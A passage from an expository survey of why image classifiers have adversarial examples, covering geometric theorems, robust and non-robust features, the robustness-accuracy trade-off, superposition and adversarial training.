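2. The gradient has at least constant size: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby: within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3.

The constants a and C do not grow with the size of the input. Suppose that f(x) is positive and the attacker walks downhill for a distance of 2a/C. By the second and third lemmas, the slope is at least 2C/3 all the way, so the output falls by at least

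(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

The network's output started at no more than a, so it is now negative. The length of the walk stays constant while the length of the input grows with the square root of the number of values, so the relative change shrinks as the number of values grows. The third lemma holds because the gradient of a large random network is spread thinly over the input. A longer version of the proof replaces the continuous walk with a single step.

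The theorem assumes a constant number of layers, widths that do not increase much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for it too. The number of channels, meaning values per position, must also grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph has three channels at any resolution. The greatest limitation is that the weights are random and untrained. Such a network has not learned to classify images, so the theorem establishes sensitivity to small changes rather than error. Training could in principle remove this sensitivity, but the theorem makes it less surprising that ordinary training does not.

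### Rare errors on two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as "Adversarial Spheres", Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a simple task to study trained networks on data they knew everything about. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network has to decide which sphere the point is on.

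They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere. It made no errors. They then ran projected gradient descent, returning every point to its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change and the search never left the data surface. The search found errors, and the nearest one to a random point on the inner sphere was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. This is a counterexample to some researchers' hypothesis that adversarial examples always lie off the surface that real data occupy.

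Small changes are enough because of the shape of high-dimensional spheres. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a polar cap with 1% of the surface begins 0.98 of the way from the centre to the pole, far from most of the surface. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of about 2.33/√500, or 0.10, and a typical point is about 0.10 away from the cap.

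A cap is also the best case. No other arrangement of errors with the same total area lies further, on average, from a random point. Gilmer and colleagues used this to show that if a model has an accuracy of p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, that a normally distributed quantity falls below with probability p. The bound holds for every model. It also makes robustness very hard to improve, because doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training data ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the bound.

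A simpler network shows how a wrong rule can be so accurate. It computes a weighted sum of the squares of 500 coordinates, and it is perfect only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million test points from each sphere, yet most of its weights were outside that range. For a random point, the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can prevent this by concentrating the point's length in coordinates whose weights are out of range. With an unlimited supply of training points, the same network learned a perfect rule and had no adversarial examples, so they are avoidable on this task despite its high dimension.

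Real images are not uniformly distributed on a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the set is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow a network with this error rate to be about five times as robust. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, therefore describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

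### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made the argument more applicable to photographs by looking at the area around one image instead of the whole data set. Suppose a network misreads 1% of the copies of an image made by adding random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value. If the boundary of the error region is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether a copy is misread. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, and it exceeds 2.33σ in 1% of cases, so the boundary must be 2.33σ from the clean image.

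The noise as a whole is much longer. In an image with n values, its length is about σ√n, or 388σ for the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input. The nearest error is thus about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would be only about 1.7σ long, and the nearest error would be further away than most noisy copies.

The same calculation explains why noise tests can be misleading. For the nearest error to be 10σ away, still a small fraction of 388σ, the error rate in noise would have to be below 10⁻²³, which is too low to measure by sampling. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, in which changes found by search made the network misclassify every image, while larger random noise caused no errors. Over 784 pixels, the changes found by search had a length of about 1.7, or 17 standard deviations of the noise, and a flat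 boundary at that distance would produce practically no errors in noise.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far they depart from flatness. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they compared the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. For most test images, the relationship was close to what a flat boundary predicts. In one case, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and projected gradient descent found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024.

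Part of the result holds for a boundary of any shape. If at least 1% of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, and a flat boundary keeps them furthest away. This theorem covers the noisy copies but not the clean image at their center. For the clean image, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error depends on the boundary being roughly flat, and it can fail. For example, an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

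Ford and colleagues concluded that if networks make this many mistakes on noisy images, we should expect them to also make mistakes on images close to ones they classify correctly. This doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can recognize.

### Too few examples and too few parameters

A network might have these errors because its training data do not determine the answer precisely enough. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) examines this with an artificial task. Each example is a list of d numbers, made by adding Gaussian noise to each entry of a centre. The centre is θ for one class and −θ for the other. The entries of θ have a size of about 1, while the noise has a standard deviation of σ, which may be much larger than 1.

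A single labelled example from the first class is enough to build an accurate classifier, which uses the example as its weights. For a new example from that class, the matching entries of θ contribute about d to the score. The noise mostly cancels out, so it contributes only about σ²√d when σ is large. The classifier is therefore accurate as long as σ² is well below √d.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The d weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the shift is about εσd, which overwhelms the score once σ exceeds 1/ε. Averaging n training examples reduces this noise to σ/√n, so the attack fails only if n exceeds roughly ε²σ². Since σ² can be as large as a fixed fraction of √d, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, while one example is always enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and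 colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this.

The gap depends on the data, though. If every value is either 1 or −1 before the attack, a classifier can round each value to the nearer of the two and undo any change smaller than 1. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits resemble this case more than photographs do, which may be one reason researchers have had more success making MNIST networks robust.

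The number of parameters, meaning adjustable weights and constants, may matter as well. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a model with p parameters that fits n examples of dimension d closely must satisfy, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/p)

Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. When it is small, only a large change to the input can alter the output much. About n parameters are generally enough to fit n examples, but the formula then gives a constant of at least √d. For inputs of length 1, a constant that large would let a change of about 1/√d flip the label, the distance that appears in the theorems on random networks. To keep the constant small as d grows, the model needs about nd parameters. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 50,000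 × 3,072, or roughly 150 million.

That figure is only a rough guide. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the relevant d may be much smaller. The theorem also assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits some of that noise, and that the inputs are spread out roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere. It guarantees a steep slope somewhere, but not necessarily near a typical image. Its condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a model with enough parameters can still be fragile.

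### How gradient training can miss a robust solution

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that training can end at a fragile network even when a robust one exists. They studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples are almost at right angles to one another. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, further training moves it towards a large-margin solution, which gives every example a clear score with weights that are as small as possible. This margin is relative to the size of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to small changes in the input. Vardi and colleagues proved that small L2 perturbations can flip the output of every network that satisfies the conditions for such a solution.

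Suppose a linear classifier has to fit m examples at right angles to each other, each of length √d. The smallest weights that give every example a score of 1 or −1, matching its label, are the sum of all the examples, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. These weights have length √(m/d), so each example is √(d/m) from the boundary. With 100 examples, that is a tenth of an example's length. An attacker can shift the input slightly against all 100 at once, because each contributes to the score. A ReLU network could instead have one neuron for each example that stays at zero unless the input is fairly similar to that example. The attacker would then have to shift the input by about half an example's length, however many examples there were.

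Photographs are far from perpendicular to one another, and modern networks have many more than two layers, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. However, Gilmer and colleagues observed a related effect when they set the weights of their simpler spheres network to values that made no errors and then continued to train it. The average loss fell, but the loss on the worst points rose rapidly, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples existed again. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and here it introduced errors in lowering that average slightly.

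### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Some theorems appear to rule out robustness altogether. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered images as points in a cube with one dimension for each pixel value. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns less than half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε. (The exponent here includes a correction that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, made to the published statement.)

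The theorem's result depends on U, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class's images are spread evenly, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for more than 99% of them. This is a tiny change, since two random points in a cube with 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart. But images spread evenly over the cube look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, which confines photographs to a very small part of the cube and makes U enormous. When U is large enough, the formula gives a probability below zero, which makes the theorem uninformative.

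To find out how large U is for real pictures, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box that holds all the images in a class and is aligned with their main directions of variation. They wrote the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of values in an image. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. At λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker may change the values by about half the brightness range on average, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Real attacks succeed with changes many times smaller, so the theorem does not explain them.

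The volume estimates are rough because most of the images were rotated, cropped or filtered copies of a few hundred originals per class, so they may understate how varied real pictures are. But the margin is very large.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, a 2023 paper, proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The seed photographs appear to meet this condition, but such concentration does not guarantee robustness. A sufficient condition also requires the classes to be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that for natural images. Trusov and colleagues argue more directly that people recognise the altered pictures correctly, so a function that does this must exist, and a large enough network could approximate it. This argument assumes that human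 vision does not have the same weakness, and it does not show that any known training method would find the function.

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that the number of pixels was the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the enlargement does not change the best achievable robustness relative to image size. Yet ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, even after training on adversarial examples, which they attributed to the greater variety of the photographs. They called the question in their title ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the change is measured.

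Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that higher resolution makes real networks more fragile. They trained 192 networks on three collections of pictures, each at four resolutions, with and without defences. The change needed to fool a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples of the seed photographs on 90% of the images fell from about four brightness steps per value at 64 × 64 pixels to under two at 400 × 400. They leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

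Geometry alone does not make this loss unavoidable. A classifier for large images could first average blocks of pixels and then use the small-image network. This classifier would lose fine detail and perhaps some accuracy, but it would be no easier to fool than the small network, because an attacker would have to change the large image by at least as much per value as the small one. Ordinary training evidently does not produce a classifier like this.

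### Class regions that fill the space

A classifier has to give a label to every point in the cube, including the vast areas that contain no photographs. Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the region a network assigns to each class extends in. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network gave the chosen class a probability above 90%, and repeated this to collect many samples. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10.

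The result was similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. The region that matched a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a randomly placed ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the full 3,072, its expected distance from a random point falls from about 22 to about 7. The effect is in the right direction, but 7 is still 14 times the usual L2 limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images, so the ellipsoid model does not explain why such small changes are enough.

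Among the 18 networks tested, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, as the idea predicts. Even the most robust networks had class regions with far more dimensions than real photographs occupy. The correlation does not show whether lower-dimensional regions make a network robust or whether training for robustness lowers their dimension as a side effect.

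## Which features the networks rely on, and how they store them

The geometric explanations describe how close a network's errors lie to ordinary images, but not which patterns a perturbation changes or why a network responds to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these patterns do predict the label. People cannot see them or do not use them, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

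### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data. Such a feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if, for some γ above zero,

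E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum covers every change δ within the attacker's budget. A robustly useful feature still agrees with the label on average after the attacker has made the worst possible change to each image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each object. The first averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second predicts the class better, because its sign is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the first. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 40. A typical object in the positive class then scores 1 + 4 = 5, and an attacker can reduce this to zero by lowering the second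 measurement by 0.125. A classifier that used only the first measurement would withstand changes up to eight times as large on a typical object, but it would be right 84% of the time instead of 99%.

The classifier in this example treats a small step in the second measurement as a large difference, but a norm limit treats steps of the same size equally in every measurement. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a similar model, vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distance people chose for limiting the attacker's changes.

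### Training on robust features alone

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to select some. They produced this network by adversarial training, which means training on worst-case perturbed inputs generated along the way. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they then did the following:

1. They picked another training image at random, whatever its class.
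2. They changed the pixels of this other image, over 1,000 gradient steps, until the robust network's last layer before the class scores responded to it much as it did to the original.
3. They stored the result with the original image's label.

The new picture should contain the features that the robust network uses, because the gradient steps put them there. Everything else comes from a random image and should not predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial examples and tested it on the standard CIFAR-10 test images. As a control, they built another data set the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

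| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training on the modified data produced a partly robust network. This result is hard to explain if adversarial examples are due entirely to the training method or the network's design.

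The new network was still much less robust than an adversarially trained one, and the gap was wider under a stronger attack. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new network's robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They concluded that the supposedly robust pictures still contain non-robust features.

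### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set in which only non-robust features indicate the correct class. They used projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to push each training image towards a wrong class until an ordinary network misclassified it, then labelled the image with that wrong class. They chose the wrong class at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in a second. In the second version, all the cats were labelled "deer" and all the dogs "frog", so every label looks wrong to a person.

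They trained new networks on these images and tested them on clean photographs with correct labels. Networks trained on the random labels were 63.3% accurate, and those trained on the shifted labels were 43.7% accurate, where guessing would score 10%. On nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted labels are the harder test because everything a person can see in the training images is misleading. The images labelled "cat" all show birds, with only a faint perturbation to indicate a cat. A network that had learned from the visible content would call a clean photograph of a bird a cat. The new network gave the correct class on 43.7% of test images and the next class in the list, which is this kind of error, on 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations with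 a robust network instead, the result was reversed, with 5.8% of answers correct and 65.5% shifted.

These results suggest why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one network will also mislead another. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned the most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often.

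### Replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, along with the researchers' replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a network in the random-label experiment could have learned partly from robust features. Random labels make the visible features useless rather than misleading, so a new network could learn from any faint trace of ordinary cat features that a perturbation towards "cat" added. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random labels using only ten robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, so some of the original result may come from robust features. When trained on the shifted labels, the classifier reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing, so Goh's objection does not undermine that version of the experiment.

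Nakkiran made the most serious objection. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), he constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful feature. To make a network f give the wrong label t, he trained ten more networks of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, and lowered the sum

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

so that the altered image x′ would fool f while the other ten still gave the correct label y. With a budget of 8/255, these images fooled f 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary ones. They fooled a newly trained network, which had played no part in the calculation, only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples.

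Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 23.7% of clean images correctly. A network trained on his examples classified 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the shifted label, so it had learned from the visible content and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise when the data have no fragile patterns to learn. In his task, every image is all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through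 the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

The original researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They claimed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing every bug would not make networks robust. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since his examples did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them.

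This reply is fair, but it leaves a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The shifted-label experiment shows that useful non-robust features exist and that ordinary attacks change them, but not how large a share of adversarial examples depend on them. The formal definition doesn't settle this either. Nakkiran called it vacuous because, for any robust feature, another function matches it on all real data but fails under small changes. Every data set therefore has non-robust features by this definition.

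Crawford and colleagues later tried to separate the two kinds of adversarial example. They took an image that fooled one network and showed it to four others, identical except for their random starting weights. If the four networks' average answer hardly changed, they counted the example as a bug in the first network. If it changed about as much as it would between two real photographs from the two classes, they concluded that the attack had altered a feature of the data. A sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs when only small changes to the image were allowed, but most altered features when larger changes were allowed.

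The bugs were also easy to disrupt. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer, like Nakkiran's, kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually classified them correctly again.

Other work extends the account beyond small photographs and deliberate attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports useful non-robust features in medical scans. In these scans, the pixels that most influence a robust network follow the anatomy more closely than those that most influence an ordinary one. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' errors to non-robust features. A feature that helps on average can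 therefore mislead a network without any attacker. *Natural Jammers* also cites research from 2023 suggesting that non-robust features are useful only when networks learn from labels. If so, non-robust features are less a general property of images than Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests.

### Why the most accurate classifier may have to be fragile

If non-robust features help with ordinary images, giving them up should cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already constructed a task in which this cost is unavoidable. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1 and d + 1 features:

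- x₁ equals y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is a normally distributed number with an average of ηy and a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that ignores x₁ and uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time.

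An attacker with an L∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. When y is 1, this moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. A shift of 0.06 hardly changes x₁, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

No classifier can avoid the choice between them. In 5% of clean examples, x₁ points to the wrong class while the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. If the attacker shifts the weak features of an example whose x₁ is correct, the result looks exactly like a clean example from the other class with a misleading x₁. The classifier will assign it to that class at least four times out of five. It can therefore get at most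 a fifth of these attacked examples right, or about 19% of all examples.

In general, if x₁ is correct with probability p and a classifier's error rate on clean examples is δ, its robust accuracy is at most

δ·p/(1 − p)

This bound also covers the few attacked examples whose x₁ was already wrong before the attack. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19%. As clean accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

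More data cannot help here, because even a classifier that knows the exact distribution has the same limit. In the artificial task that Schmidt and colleagues studied, by contrast, robustness only required more examples. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, on their task, adversarial training finds the robust rule, which is 95% accurate with or without an attack, while a standard linear method finds the fragile rule. They noted that adversarial examples would transfer between any classifiers that rely on the weak features.

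*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples. The attack makes the weak features typical of the wrong class, so a judge who knew the distribution would usually choose that class. Whether the classifier is wrong then depends on who decides the correct label. If x₁ represents what people can see and the weak features represent what they can't, a person would keep the original label and call the new one a mistake.

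Photographs may not resemble this task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images of different classes in the usual test sets are well separated. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on them. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. Real robust networks may therefore lose accuracy because of training methods rather than a limit set by the data.

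### Superposition

Networks may also be fragile because of how they store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, develop a suggestion that Elhage and colleagues made in 2022. In this account, a feature is something that the network represents internally, such as "fur" or "wheel", rather than a pattern in the data. Each feature i has a direction fᵢ in the space of a layer's outputs, and the layer's state h is approximately a sum of the active features:

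h = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and b is a constant.

A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features than this if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The cost is interference. If the directions have length 1, a later layer that tries to read the strength of feature j, ignoring constants, gets

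aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(fᵢ·fⱼ), with the sum over every i other than j

The extra sum is crosstalk from the other active features. Most features are inactive on any given image, so the sum is usually small. The network can remove it by learning a negative bias, which pushes small false readings below zero, where a ReLU discards them.

Suppose feature j overlaps with each of 99 other features by either +0.2 or −0.2. If two of these are active with strength 1, they contribute at most 0.4, and a bias of −0.4 suppresses the false signal. An attacker can instead change all 99 by only 0.05, raising those that overlap positively and lowering those that overlap negatively. The contributions then add up to 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, more than the bias can suppress. A larger bias would block this attack, but it would also suppress the real feature when it is weak. Training for low average loss favours a bias that suits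 the usual amount of interference, while the attacker looks for the worst case. In a network with many layers, false signals from one layer become inputs to the next, where an attacker can build on them.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. Sparse features rarely interfere with one another, so the model learns to store more of them. They trained 30 models, ranging from one in which every feature was always active to one in which each was active 10% of the time. They measured superposition as the number of features stored per hidden unit, and vulnerability as the extra reconstruction error an attacker could cause by changing the input by 10% of its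 length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the model arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

They then intervened in the other direction by training new models on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, these models stored fewer features per hidden unit than ordinary models. In one comparison, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models often withstood attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the features are arranged probably matters too.

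The evidence from a real image network is weaker. Nobody knows the true features of ResNet18, a standard ImageNet classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not count them. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. They expected the outputs to be harder to rebuild when a layer has more superposition. The reconstruction error was lower for versions of ResNet18 with more adversarial training. Adversarial examples also activated more dictionary entries than clean images did. In the last group of layers, examples made with projected gradient descent activated about 351 entries, compared with 126 for clean images.

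Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower error, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, some of which may make its outputs easier to reconstruct. They also had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18 and see whether robustness changed too. The causal evidence linking superposition to vulnerability therefore comes from the toy models, and even there, changing the sparsity changes the inputs as well as the superposition.

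In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spreads its activity over its dictionary. Adversarial training reduced this number in networks with little capacity for a difficult task, as the theory predicts, but increased it in wide networks or on easy tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Their method also depends on sparse autoencoders, so the results are not conclusive, but they are evidence against a simple rule that robust networks store fewer features.

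Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues ran the most detailed test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). They built small networks for which they could calculate the ideal attack from the overlaps between features. Projected gradient descent found almost the same attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

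Their experiments suggest that attacks can also transfer because networks arrange features in similar ways. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the input features were independent and networks with different starting weights arranged them differently. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded. They concluded that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

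### Whether more capacity or better data would help

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a fragile network has learned real patterns in photographs that people do not use. If superposition is the main cause, the network may have learned the same features that people use but stored them in a way that makes them interfere with each other too much. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks fits both accounts, because networks could share either non-robust features or patterns of interference. The shifted-label experiment does not cleanly separate the accounts either, because Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network could learn from.

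The accounts differ on whether a larger network should be more robust. A useful non-robust feature remains useful however many neurons a network has, so extra capacity alone should not stop a network from using it. Under superposition, extra dimensions should reduce interference unless the network uses them to represent more features. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes without adding dimensions. Bereska and colleagues' wide networks became robust while representing more features, which suggests that capacity can help, but these networks were also adversarially trained.

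More photographs of the same kind should do little under either account, because they would contain the same non-robust features and would not give the network more dimensions. But removing non-robust features from the data should help a network that relies on them, as it did to some extent in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. It should help less if the problem is crosstalk, unless it also leaves fewer features to store. Correcting wrong labels would deal with a third cause, the memorised errors in Nakkiran's black and white images.

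Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that the best remedy also depends on the attack. They found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, protected specifically against bugs. Adversarial training protected against both kinds of example, but on CIFAR-10 an attacker with a budget of 32/255 could still change the features the network relied on.

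## What defences achieve and how they are tested

Most defences against adversarial examples have failed under careful testing. The main exception is adversarial training, which nearly all the models at the top of the public rankings use. It somewhat reduces accuracy on unmodified images and requires a lot of computing power.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

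min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause by changing the image within the budget, and training adjusts the network to minimise it. If training could bring this worst-case loss close to zero, no change within the budget would fool the network on a typical image.

For each batch of images, the training program does the following:

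1. It runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on every image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps.
2. It computes the network's loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
3. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

The program has to alter the images again each time they come up, because every update to the weights changes which perturbations work.

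The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst possible change may be slightly different for the new weights. Danskin's theorem shows that this is valid if the loss is smooth, because the gradient at the worst change is also a gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds the worst change only approximately. The loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

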